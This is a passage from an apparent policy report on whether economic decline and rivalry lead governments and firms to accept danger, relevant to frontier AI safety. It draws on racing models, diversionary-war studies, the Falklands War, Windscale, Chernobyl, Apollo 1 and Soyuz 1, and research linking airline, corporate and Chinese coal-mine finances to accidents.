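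*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the downside of racing in more detail. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. When they race, they put half their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the transition takes 18 months.

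In Gan's equations, modest safety research barely slows a competitor. A company that doubled safety's share of its computing power to 10 percent by cutting capability research would take about 18.6 months instead of 18 to make the same progress, and its safety knowledge would grow about 21 percent faster. If it took the computing power from customers instead, it would not be delayed, but it would lose revenue.

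Modest safety research would leave most of the danger in place. Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at racing speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Raising the share each company devotes to safety to 25 percent lowers the chance only to 53.6 percent. If a common rule held back capability research at all three companies, development would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. Most of the benefit comes from having more time to learn, which competitors don't want to give up.

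In Gan's model, companies race partly because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others, and partly because each wants to beat the others to a prize. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule if the starting danger is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if it is 25 percent. Removing the prize second closes less of the gap, and averaging the two orders gives 65 and 44 percent, respectively. These figures illustrate one set of assumptions about companies and don't measure how governments behave, but they support the idea that rivalry can produce a great deal of danger without economic distress.

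Greater danger does not deter racing in Tan's model, but it can in another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh. As Gan describes it, two companies in that model race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high.

In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that managing risk can help a country compete. Jackson separates the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of using it. Jackson expects accidents and misuse to reduce the benefits during the marathon, so a runner-up that handles them better could overtake the winner of the sprint. In Jackson's example, the runner-up does so with costs only 5 percent lower.

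The larger those costs are, the sooner the runner-up catches up. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner starts two years earlier. If accidents cost the winner 95 a year and the runner-up 5 percent less, the runner-up's total net benefit overtakes the winner's about four years after the winner started. If accidents cost the winner 50 a year and the runner-up still 5 percent less, it takes 42 years, and few governments plan that far ahead.

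Jackson's argument is mostly about using AI safely after somebody has developed it, and it doesn't show that testing a frontier system before release takes no time. Jackson accepts that if the race is only a sprint, managing risk gives almost no advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that making a powerful technology safer can also tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, which can cancel some or all of the safety benefit.

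Jackson's strategy is attractive to a country with a weak economy because it is fairly cheap. The country avoids the expense of the sprint and can learn from the winner's mistakes. But its government would have to believe that the winner won't use its lead to shut everyone else out, and the governments most afraid of falling behind are the least likely to believe that.

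## Do leaders in trouble at home start more conflicts abroad?

Political scientists have used records of wars and crises to test whether leaders in trouble start diversionary conflicts. Their results are the largest body of evidence on whether insecure leaders gamble.

The diversionary claim requires that trouble at home make a leader want a foreign success more, and that conflict make the leader safer in office. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, list three reasons scholars have given for expecting this. A leader can blame a foreign enemy for failures at home. A foreign threat may lead citizens to put aside their quarrels with the leader (rallying around the flag). The third reason is gambling for resurrection, which can make sense even if citizens don't rally.

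Glaeser (2006), in *The Political Economy of Warfare*, explains why sensible voters might keep a leader who has started a harmful war. In the model, voters know how well the current leader runs a war but not how well a challenger would, so they hesitate to switch once the fighting begins. Let v be the value of holding office in peacetime, c the amount by which a war reduces that value, and P the leader's chance of keeping office without a war. Starting a war then pays for the leader if it raises that chance by more than

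P × c / (v − c)

Suppose office is worth 10 to a leader and a war reduces that value by 1. A leader with an 80 percent chance of staying in office benefits from war only if it raises that chance by almost 9 percentage points, while one with a 30 percent chance needs a rise of only about 3. If office is worth 50, as it might be to a dictator who can take a share of the country's wealth, the thresholds fall to 1.6 and 0.6 points. Unpopular leaders and dictators therefore have the strongest motive for war, provided that voters think they are good at it.

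### American presidents

Much of the early statistical work dealt with American presidents, and it gave conflicting answers. Ostrom and Job argued in 1986 that presidents are more likely to use force when they are popular, because they can then survive a failure. Hess and Orphanides reported in 1995 that the United States entered more conflicts when a president seeking a second term faced a weak economy. Chiozza and Goemans reviewed this literature and found little support for the idea that leaders use conflict to divert attention from trouble at home, and mixed evidence that conflict raises public support for them.

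Glaeser studied American wars between 1896 and 1975 and found no solid evidence that presidents sought war to win elections. The pressure usually came from politicians out of power, who could demand toughness without having to run the war themselves. Nationalists pushed William McKinley toward war with Spain in 1898, and Republicans attacked Harry Truman for weakness in Asia before the Korean War. Lyndon Johnson's recorded conversations show that he escalated in Vietnam partly because he feared similar attacks. These presidents did worry about their political standing, but they were responding to their critics rather than inventing a conflict to distract voters.

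### A study of 1,505 leaders

Chiozza and Goemans collected data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. For each year a leader was in power, they recorded whether the leader started an international crisis by threatening or using force, and whether the leader lost office. After dropping years with missing information, they had 7,776 observations.

They had to allow for cause running in both directions, since a weak leader may start a crisis and a crisis may weaken a leader. They first estimated both risks for every leader from the same list of facts, which included the leader's age, the type of government, economic growth and the number of neighboring countries. They then used the estimated risk of losing office to explain who started crises, and the estimated risk of starting a crisis to explain who lost office. Their equation for crises has the form

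Pr(crisis) = Φ(−0.330R + other factors)

Φ is the same function as in Goemans and Fey's model, and R is the leader's estimated risk of losing office, before Φ converts it into a probability. The minus sign means that leaders at greater risk start fewer crises, which contradicts the diversionary claim. An average autocrat at peace had about a 7 percent chance of losing office in a given year and a 1.4 percent chance of starting a crisis. If R rose by 1, the chance of losing office would rise to about 32 percent, and the chance of starting a crisis would fall to about 0.6 percent.

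| Type of government | Yearly chance of starting a crisis, low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. The pattern looks similar in every row partly because the equation has a single coefficient for all governments, so we cannot use it to tell whether insecure autocrats behave differently from insecure democrats.

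The study also found no rally effect. Among leaders at peace, those at high risk of starting a crisis were between 3.6 times (in democracies) and 6.2 times (in autocracies) as likely to lose office as those at low risk.

Winning a conflict did, however, help leaders stay in office. A democratic leader's yearly chance of losing office was 16.8 percent at peace, 8.6 percent after a victory, 9.2 percent after a draw and 14.9 percent after a defeat. By these figures, an insecure leader had little to lose by starting a crisis, so it is puzzling that so few did. One possible reason is that leaders avoid conflicts they expect to lose badly. If so, the figures understate the risk of conflict for a desperate leader with no good opportunity.

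Chiozza and Goemans's results on economic growth bear most directly on decline. They measured growth by the yearly change in energy use per person, a rough substitute for output. Faster growth made leaders more secure, and secure leaders started more crises. But among equally secure leaders, those with faster growth started fewer crises, although the evidence for this is weaker. The two effects roughly canceled out, so growth had no detectable effect overall. A slump may therefore give a leader more reason both to want a conflict and to fear one.

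The method assumes that certain factors affect a leader's risk of losing office but have no other influence on crises, which is hard to check. For these factors, the study used the leader's age, the usual length of tenure in the country and the outcomes of conflicts. Age is a questionable choice because older leaders may be warier of war for reasons unrelated to their jobs. When Chiozza and Goemans let the outcomes of conflicts influence crises directly, the main effect stayed negative but shrank by half, from −0.330 to −0.165. The result still supports the finding that insecure leaders are more cautious, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

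### What leaders expect after losing office

The 2003 study counted an election defeat and a coup as the same kind of event. Goemans's 2008 study separated the two and showed that forcible removals are much more dangerous for leaders than ordinary ones. It also found that conflict barely changed a leader's risk of an ordinary exit but did affect the risk of a forcible one.

Chiozza and Goemans developed this distinction in their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*. According to the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, a summary of Goemans's research, leaders who expect to leave office in the ordinary way try to avoid conflict, while those who fear a coup have reasons to seek it. One reason is that a war lets them send likely plotters to the front.

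Debs and Goemans (2010) applied similar reasoning to bargaining before a war. In their model, leaders make concessions more readily if the result will hardly affect their hold on office and losing office is not dangerous. A general who expects to be executed if he loses power may prefer to fight over a disputed island that a president who expects a safe retirement could give up. Debs and Goemans found that their theory predicted which kinds of nondemocratic government became involved in wars.

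If this work is right, an economic slowdown encourages leaders to gamble only where it makes a violent removal more likely.

### Why the studies disagree

Leaders in trouble at home may want a conflict abroad but be unable to find one, because rivals who know a leader is desperate can avoid quarrels or make concessions until the danger passes. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* tested this idea on rivals of the United States and found qualified support for the claim that they cooperate more when the American economy is doing badly. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to become the targets of crises. If rivals behave this way, counting only the conflicts that happened will underestimate how willing troubled leaders were to take risks.

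Researchers also mean different things by trouble, such as low approval ratings, high unemployment or street protests. None of these necessarily means that a leader is about to lose office, since a president may be two years from an election, a prime minister may have a loyal majority, and a dictator may have the army's support. Definitions of conflict also vary, from a brief exchange of fire to a full war.

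Some evidence for diversion comes from a conflict that was already under way. In a study described by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, researchers compared 1.87 million ceasefire violations in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, recorded between April 2015 and February 2022, with protests in Russia. They found evidence that the Russian side escalated the fighting to divert attention from the protests. More shelling along an existing front line is much less risky than a new war, so leaders may often choose such small diversions while avoiding the large ones that the theory of gambling for resurrection describes.

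The choice of opponent is another clue to motive. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* summarizes a 2017 study by Haynes, who found that diversionary conflicts during unrest were more likely to target stronger states. Haynes found no evidence that they targeted traditional enemies or nearby countries. A leader looking for a scapegoat would probably pick an old enemy, while one trying to prove their competence might prefer a strong opponent.

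### The Falklands War

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is the case scholars most often cite as a diversionary war. Britain had controlled the islands since 1833, and Argentina claimed them as the Malvinas. The Argentine military had taken power in 1976, promising order and prosperity. As many as 30,000 people disappeared in its campaign against the left. The military's economic reforms left the country with high inflation, rising unemployment and stagnant wages. In December 1981 General Leopoldo Galtieri became president at the head of a new junta, the small group of commanders who ran the country.

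Argentina's junta ordered the invasion of the Falklands before the large union protest of March 30, 1982, so the protest can't have frightened it into invading three days later, as the popular story claims. Weisiger (2013) notes in *Logics of War* that the junta gave the order on March 26 and that the ships sailed on March 28. On January 5, the junta had told the military to prepare invasion plans. It moved the invasion forward because a dispute over South Georgia, another British island, made it fear that Britain would soon send reinforcements.

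Weisiger still thinks that domestic politics contributed. The junta needed a success, could find none at home and expected to do badly in a separate territorial dispute with Chile. Earlier Argentine governments could have invaded too, but they had judged the risk too high. Weisiger thinks the junta went ahead only because it underestimated that risk. It had no military plans beyond the landing and started sending soldiers home almost immediately. Near the end of the war, Galtieri said that a British response had seemed "scarcely possible and totally improbable."

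Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, reject both parts of this explanation. They use testimony that an Argentine commission collected in 1982 and 1983 and the government declassified in 2012. The officers who planned the invasion testified that the junta had decided on it by late December 1981, when, according to Schenoni and colleagues, Galtieri faced no unrest. The junta also prepared no publicity campaign. The economy minister learned of the landing only afterward, and the intelligence secretary, who was best placed to organize propaganda, found out that same night.

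The same files suggest that the junta may have expected resistance. At least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 warned of a substantial British military response. Admiral Jorge Anaya, a member of the junta, told the commission that "we could never win a war against Great Britain."

In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) chose Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus because diversionary theory should explain them easily, but he found surprisingly little support for it in either case. In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, Arquilla and Rasmussen (2002) argue that Argentine civil society was too demobilized to make a diversion necessary.

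The evidence against a simple diversion is strong, but the testimony should be treated with some caution. The witnesses were explaining a lost war to an official inquiry, and few would have wanted to admit that they had sent conscripts to die for the junta's popularity. The claim that Galtieri faced no unrest in December also needs qualification. According to Weisiger, the junta was already losing support in 1981, and Galtieri's predecessor lost the presidency because he could not deal with the country's problems. A leader can also receive an intelligence warning and not believe it, and Galtieri's statement and the lack of preparation suggest that this is at least part of what happened.

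Recent historians believe that Galtieri agreed to the invasion in exchange for the navy's support for his presidency. Schenoni and colleagues cite this against the diversionary theory, but it supports a different version of the argument about insecure leaders. If the historians are right, Galtieri accepted the risk to win over a few admirals rather than a discontented public. The admirals belonged to his selectorate, so their support was valuable to him even without public protest.

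Schenoni and colleagues blame relative decline for Argentina's invasion of the Falklands. Argentina fell from the world's eighth-largest economy in 1960 to the 22nd in 1980, while Brazil and Mexico pulled ahead. Schools taught that neighbors and foreign powers had taken much of the nation's rightful territory. Schenoni and colleagues use prospect theory to argue that Argentina's leaders saw themselves as recovering losses and so accepted bad odds. The junta was small and isolated, and had nobody to correct this bias.

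The junta was popular in 1978, so that year offers a partial test. Argentina had just won the soccer World Cup and the economy was recovering. Yet that December the junta sent ships to seize islands it disputed with Chile, and it suspended the operation only when a storm struck off the Chilean coast. The pope then agreed to mediate. A sense of national loss could explain this episode more easily than fear of losing office, but so could nationalism, which doesn't require economic decline. Most of the declining great powers that MacDonald and Parent studied retrenched, so the Argentine case at most shows that decline can encourage a gamble when leaders also have lost territory to recover and nobody to restrain them.

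The invasion did rally the public, and protests against the government turned into celebrations overnight. But because the junta's popularity and legitimacy now depended on the islands, it could not give up sovereignty over them, even as a British fleet approached and the chances of holding them shrank. Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on June 14. When Galtieri gathered a crowd to support further resistance, people chanted that "the boys were killed; the chiefs sold them out." The junta soon lost power.

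### From war to AI

An insecure leader has less to gain from taking risks with AI than from starting a war. Soldiers can raise a flag over a captured town within hours, but a government that waives a safety test has nothing comparable to celebrate, and AI is often unpopular. A leader at war can also send potential plotters to the front, which has no obvious equivalent in AI development.

Some of the restraints on war are also missing from AI policy, though. A foreign rival can avoid a fight with a desperate leader, but it can't stop that leader from relaxing AI rules at home. Voters notice a war and its casualties, but few would notice that officials had shortened a test. The insecure leaders in the 2003 study may have been cautious because they feared a visible failure, and a leader who expects to leave office before an AI failure appears has less reason to be cautious.

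The study also raises the possibility that secure governments accept more danger from AI because they can survive a failure. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson gave the same explanation for why secure leaders start more wars. It would apply only to AI failures that leave the government in place.

A bargain like the one between Galtieri and the navy is easier to imagine in AI policy than a diversion aimed at the public. A leader could relax safety rules to win the support of generals, party officials or wealthy donors who want faster development, even if most citizens disliked it. Opponents who won't have to answer for an accident can also accuse a president of letting a rival win the race, which is the kind of pressure Glaeser describes. Neither growth rates nor approval ratings would reliably reveal these pressures.

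## Does economic trouble lower safety standards in dangerous technology?

Findings about war may be a poor guide to AI, because someone has to decide to start a war, while a dangerous technology can become more dangerous just because its owner puts off repairs or hires too few inspectors. A leader too cautious to invade a neighbor might still tolerate worn valves and hurried tests.

Economic trouble can lower safety standards in two ways. Some owners want to pay for safety but lack the money. Others could pay but choose to take the risk because somebody else would bear most of the loss, as with the insolvent savings and loan associations.

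Suppose a safety system costs $2 million and removes a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost $50 million. A company worth $60 million should buy it, since its owners would then have $58 million for certain instead of $55 million on average. But it can't if it has no cash and no bank will lend to it. The owners of a company worth only $3 million can't lose more than that in an accident, so they would have $1 million with the system and $2.7 million on average without it. A $2 million loan would therefore allow the larger company to buy the system, but the smaller one will buy it only if a regulator requires it.

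### The Windscale fire

On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, found uranium burning inside a reactor that made material for nuclear bombs. The fire was the worst nuclear accident in British history, and it looks like a clear example of a declining power accepting danger to keep its international standing.

The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946. British leaders feared losing their place among the great powers, and in January 1947 they decided to build their own bomb. William Penney, the physicist in charge of designing it, argued that a country had to build one to count as a first-class power. The Americans had pursued several routes to a bomb at once, but Britain could afford only one. It chose plutonium because a uranium enrichment plant would have cost about ten times as much as a reactor for the same number of bombs.

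Some of the early decisions were careful. Engineers chose to cool the two reactors with air partly because a water-cooled reactor might run out of control if it lost its water, though the water design also risked a two-year delay. With air cooling, smoke from any fire would go straight up the chimney. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the physicist John Cockcroft recommended filters, but the builders ignored the concern until late in construction, and engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies." Britain paid for the filters despite the expense and the delay they caused.

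In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well, and its designers wanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Britain had to hurry because the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing limits on nuclear testing that might begin in 1958. It had no time to build a new reactor to make tritium, so managers used the existing ones at Windscale.

They loaded the first reactor with enriched uranium and with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which produced tritium but burned easily. They also trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges, which made the reactor hotter and raised its output. Technical staff warned about both changes, but managers dismissed them. After one successful production run, managers assumed that the extra heat did not matter and began full production. But the changes had created new hot spots, and the thermometers were still in the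 positions chosen for the original design.

Graphite, which made up most of the core, stores energy when neutrons strike it and can release that energy suddenly as heat. Operators prevented this by warming the core from time to time to release the energy slowly. They began a release on October 7. The next day they thought it was dying out, so they heated the reactor again. On October 10 they looked inside and saw glowing cartridges. Carbon dioxide failed to put out the fire, so on October 11 they pumped in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and shut off the air.

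The filters trapped about 95 percent of the radioactive dust. Officials destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland for around a month. Calculations based on the radiation released suggest about 100 additional deaths from cancer, but recent studies of the population have not found such an increase.

Penney led the official inquiry, although his own bomb program had needed the tritium. According to Sun's account of the accident, Penney accepted that the special cartridges had spread the fire but insisted that the Windscale team had mainly caused it by starting the second heating too soon and too fast. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that the full report would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States, so he published only a summary, and the full report stayed secret for 30 years.

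The deadline contributed more to the accident than lack of money did. A richer program would have had spare reactors, as the Americans did at their Savannah River plant. By 1957, though, Britain could not have built a new reactor before 1958, however much it spent.

The case is also weak evidence about slowdowns, because Britain was prosperous in 1957. That July, Macmillan told an audience that "most of our people have never had it so good." But the country was in relative decline and trying to keep its rank cheaply, cutting back while it took risks with technology. A defense review in April set out plans to end conscription and cut the armed forces from about 690,000 people to 375,000 while relying more on nuclear weapons.

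Whether this was a deliberate bet depends on how dangerous the managers thought it was. They had heard the warnings, but the successful first run seems to have convinced them that the danger was small, which would make them overconfident rather than desperate. Their superiors had little reason to regret the policy, because Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb on November 8, less than a month after the fire, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the following July.

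### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous faults. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up and turned even more water to steam. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered to stop the reaction. Graphite sections at the lower end of the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived, so an emergency shutdown could begin with a surge of power.

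Soviet specialists knew about both problems. A 1975 accident at a plant near Leningrad had shown how unstable the design could be, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had revealed the effect of the rods. The designers informed other plants and planned changes, but nobody had made those changes at Chernobyl by 1986.

Cost helps explain why the Soviet Union built such a reactor. Existing factories could make its parts, whereas the main alternative needed huge steel vessels that few factories could produce. The RBMK ran on cheap, slightly enriched uranium and could take new fuel without shutting down. A full containment building for such a large reactor would have been very expensive, and the RBMK had only partial containment. After the accident, engineers made the remaining RBMKs more stable by raising the enrichment of their fuel and adding neutron absorbers, which raised their running costs.

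Output targets also contributed. Officials declared the fourth reactor ready in the last days of December 1983, in time to meet the annual plan, even though engineers had not yet shown that its turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout as it slowed down. The 1986 accident happened during another attempt to test this. The regional electricity controller asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero. Operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it and went ahead with the test at much lower power than planned. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor exploded within seconds.

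The operators did not know that the button could make the power rise. Soviet officials blamed them at an international meeting that August. In 1992 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier account and gave more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

This secrecy was much older than the Soviet slowdown. In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and Soviet officials did not acknowledge it until 1989. The Soviet economy was growing fast then, and still was when planners chose the RBMK in the 1960s. Managers had to meet output targets whether or not the economy was growing quickly. Chernobyl therefore supports the claim that saving money can make a technology more dangerous, but it doesn't show that stagnation made Soviet leaders more willing to take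 risks.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The space race is a better case for separating rivalry from economic weakness, because a rich country and a poorer one pursued the same goal. By most estimates, the American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one in the 1960s. The American economy grew by 6.6 percent in 1966, when NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending. The two countries lost crew members within three months of each other.

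On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. Faulty wiring probably started the fire, and the rising pressure held the hatch shut because it opened inward. Officials had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

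NASA had plenty of money, but it had to meet President John F. Kennedy's promise to land on the moon by the end of the decade. In December 1965 the program's director had sent the spacecraft's builder a harsh review of its late and careless work. NASA had also grown complacent because it had used pure oxygen on all its previous crewed flights without a fire.

Vladimir Komarov died on April 24, 1967, when the parachutes of his Soyuz 1 spacecraft failed. Three uncrewed test flights had already gone badly. The first spacecraft could not hold its orientation, the second ended in an explosion on the launchpad, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. But no Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while the Americans had flown ten crewed missions. Soviet leaders wanted a success for the 50th anniversary year of the Russian Revolution.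 A second spacecraft with three cosmonauts was due to launch a day after Komarov's, and its parachute would probably have failed too.

The United States was richer than the Soviet Union but no safer in 1967, so a race can lower standards without a shortage of money. That agrees with the models of racing, in which the gap between rivals matters more than their wealth. The two space programs responded to their fatal accidents in similar ways, and both resumed crewed flights in October 1968.

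Lack of money did affect testing elsewhere in the Soviet program. To save time and money, Soviet engineers never built a stand to test-fire the whole first stage of their moon rocket, the N1, and all four N1 launches failed. The Americans did build such a stand for their own moon rocket.

Of these cases, Komarov's flight comes closest to deliberate risk-taking, since officials approved it after three bad tests. But it provides little evidence about the effects of decline, because the Soviet economy, though poorer than the American one, was growing by about 5 percent a year.

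Rivalry also kept each side from learning from the other's mistakes. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet cosmonaut in training, died in 1961 in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and Soviet officials concealed this until 1986. NASA might have taken more care with Apollo 1 if it had known. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safer when rivals don't know each other's capabilities, but that benefit doesn't extend to hiding accidents.

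### What famous accidents hide

Historians study disasters more than they study risky projects that ended safely, so they know much less about the risks that did not go wrong. Suppose five in six dangerous projects face a tight deadline and deadlines have no effect on safety. Five in six accidents will still happen on projects with a tight deadline, and investigators will find evidence of hurry in every one of those.

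Successful gambles are easy to overlook. In December 1968, NASA sent three astronauts around the moon on Apollo 8. Their rocket, the Saturn V, had never carried a crew, and two of its engines had shut down early on its previous flight. NASA hurried partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would send people around the moon first. People remember Apollo 8 as a triumph, but if the rocket had failed, the mission would now be the standard example of schedule pressure, even though the US economy was booming at the time.

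A list of famous accidents also omits struggling governments that took care and secretive ones that hid their failures. To find out whether economic trouble makes accidents more common, researchers need records that cover years without accidents as well as years with them.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines must report accidents that kill or seriously injure people or badly damage an aircraft, and such events are hard to conceal. Rose estimated the expected number of accidents with an equation of the form

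accidents = departures × exp(a − 0.969 × profit margin + other factors)

The profit margin is an airline's operating profit as a share of revenue in the previous year. Rose used the previous year because an accident can itself reduce profits. The other factors include average flight length, experience and changes over time in technology and regulation.

A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents. At the industry's accident rate in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. If profits had no real effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it doesn't merely reflect managers who are poor at both safety and business.

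Small airlines seemed to account for most of the effect, and the largest showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to settle this, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that did not end in an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Among large ones, higher profits went with slightly more reports, perhaps because reporting depends on an airline's honesty as well as its safety. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have differed because regulators watched them more closely or because they could raise money more easily.

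The results fit both causes in the example at the start of this section, and Rose could not tell them apart. Dionne and colleagues (1997) later found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. This fits the theory of a deliberate bet, because the owners of these airlines had the least to lose, but these airlines were probably also the shortest of cash.

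Newer research suggests that the poorest airlines aren't always the most dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident.

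The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports a similar finding by Caskey and Ozel in other industries, where companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that easily beat them or missed them completely. Cutting back on safety helps a manager reach a target only when the shortfall is small. March and Shapira's theory of targets and survival points would predict this pattern. If governments behave the same way, a growth target just out of reach may be more dangerous than a deep recession.

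### Company finances and workplace injuries

The best evidence on how a lack of money affects safety comes from Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They combined government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. About 4 percent of workers were injured in an average year.

When a company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by about 22 percentage points, a typical difference in the data, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much a government inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that the cost of accidents caused the debt.

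Something else, such as bad management, might still have raised both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that, for reasons unrelated to safety, changed how much cash companies had. They matched each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one and compared how injuries changed.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect on cash | Estimated change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
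| 2004 tax cut on profits brought home from abroad | Those of companies with foreign profits | More | −8.7% |
| Credit squeeze of 2007–08 | Those of companies with large debts about to fall due | Less | +11.9% |
| Rising oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | More | −8.4% |

The last column shows the change for a typical swing in cash flow, which was bigger than most companies experienced in these events. Each test has weaknesses. Injuries at the affected workplaces were already following a different trend from injuries elsewhere before the credit squeeze, and the oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so the three tests are nearly independent and their errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

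The tax cut is the most useful event for separating the two causes. It helped companies with profitable foreign operations, and few of those companies can have been close to ruin. They had no reason to gamble for survival, yet injuries fell when they received more cash. Apparently they had been forgoing worthwhile safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw explain that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

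*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces also become less safe after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control. This is hard to explain as a gamble by desperate owners. Creditors gain little if a risky bet succeeds and lose heavily if it fails, so they usually want a struggling company to be careful. But they also want it to cut costs, and safety suffers in the general cutbacks.

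Some of the evidence conflicts. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a smaller study from 2003 in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but they point out that a company can become more dangerous without breaking any rule an inspector would check.

### Coal mines and the officials who supervised them

In the cases so far, companies made the decisions. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) examines what happened when China's government changed who supervised struggling coal mines. China's most important state mines lost money in the 1990s. In 1998 the central government handed them to the provinces, hoping to make them more profitable, and put the provinces in charge of supervising safety too. It took safety supervision back in February 2001.

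In Jia and Nie's model, a provincial government earns tax revenue from coal and can take a bribe for letting a mine use cheaper, more dangerous methods. Officials are punished only if an accident happens and becomes known. Suppose a dangerous mine has a 10 percent chance of an accident, half of all accidents come to light, and an official's career is worth 100. The expected punishment is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, and an official who gains 6 from the arrangement will accept it. If newspapers raise the chance of exposure to 80 percent, the expected punishment rises to 8 and the official refuses. (The numbers are invented.)

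An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), gives detailed results for 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. While the provinces supervised the mines, deaths rose by 1.0 to 1.3 per million tons of coal, about half the average rate of 2.45. The statistical evidence is modest for this overall rise and stronger for a difference between provinces.

Jia and Nie looked up the birthplaces of the 71 vice governors in charge of safety. They reasoned that an official born in the province would know more people there and could more easily make a corrupt deal. During the three years of provincial control, provinces with a local vice governor had about four more deaths per million tons than the others. The difference was absent in 1996 and 1997, appeared in 1998 and had mostly disappeared by 2001. This timing makes it unlikely that local officials had just been given the most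 dangerous mines. However, birthplace is only indirect evidence of bribery.

The mines changed hands because they were losing money, so economic trouble started this chain of events. But officials who profited from coal accepted risks to miners, and nothing suggests that these officials were about to lose their jobs. The extra deaths therefore don't fit a simple lack of money or a gamble for political survival.

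Economic booms can also lower safety standards. After an accident at the Jinshangou mine in 2016, Chinese authorities warned that soaring coal prices were encouraging illegal mining and poor supervision, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. The mine's owners had raised pay from 60 to 70 yuan per ton, and workers said the owners expected them to give up their days off. Collusion between mine operators and officials may also have continued after the reforms. Probe International (2026), an advocacy group, reported allegations that the two groups had colluded before a disaster in 2026, in which 123 of the miners were unregistered and early reports understated the number of deaths.

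### When officials are judged by safety figures

In February 2004, after a series of serious accidents, China's central government gave every province yearly limits on accidental deaths, with separate limits for road accidents, fires, coal mining and other categories. Exceeding them hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017) studied the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*. Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, while the economy was growing quickly.

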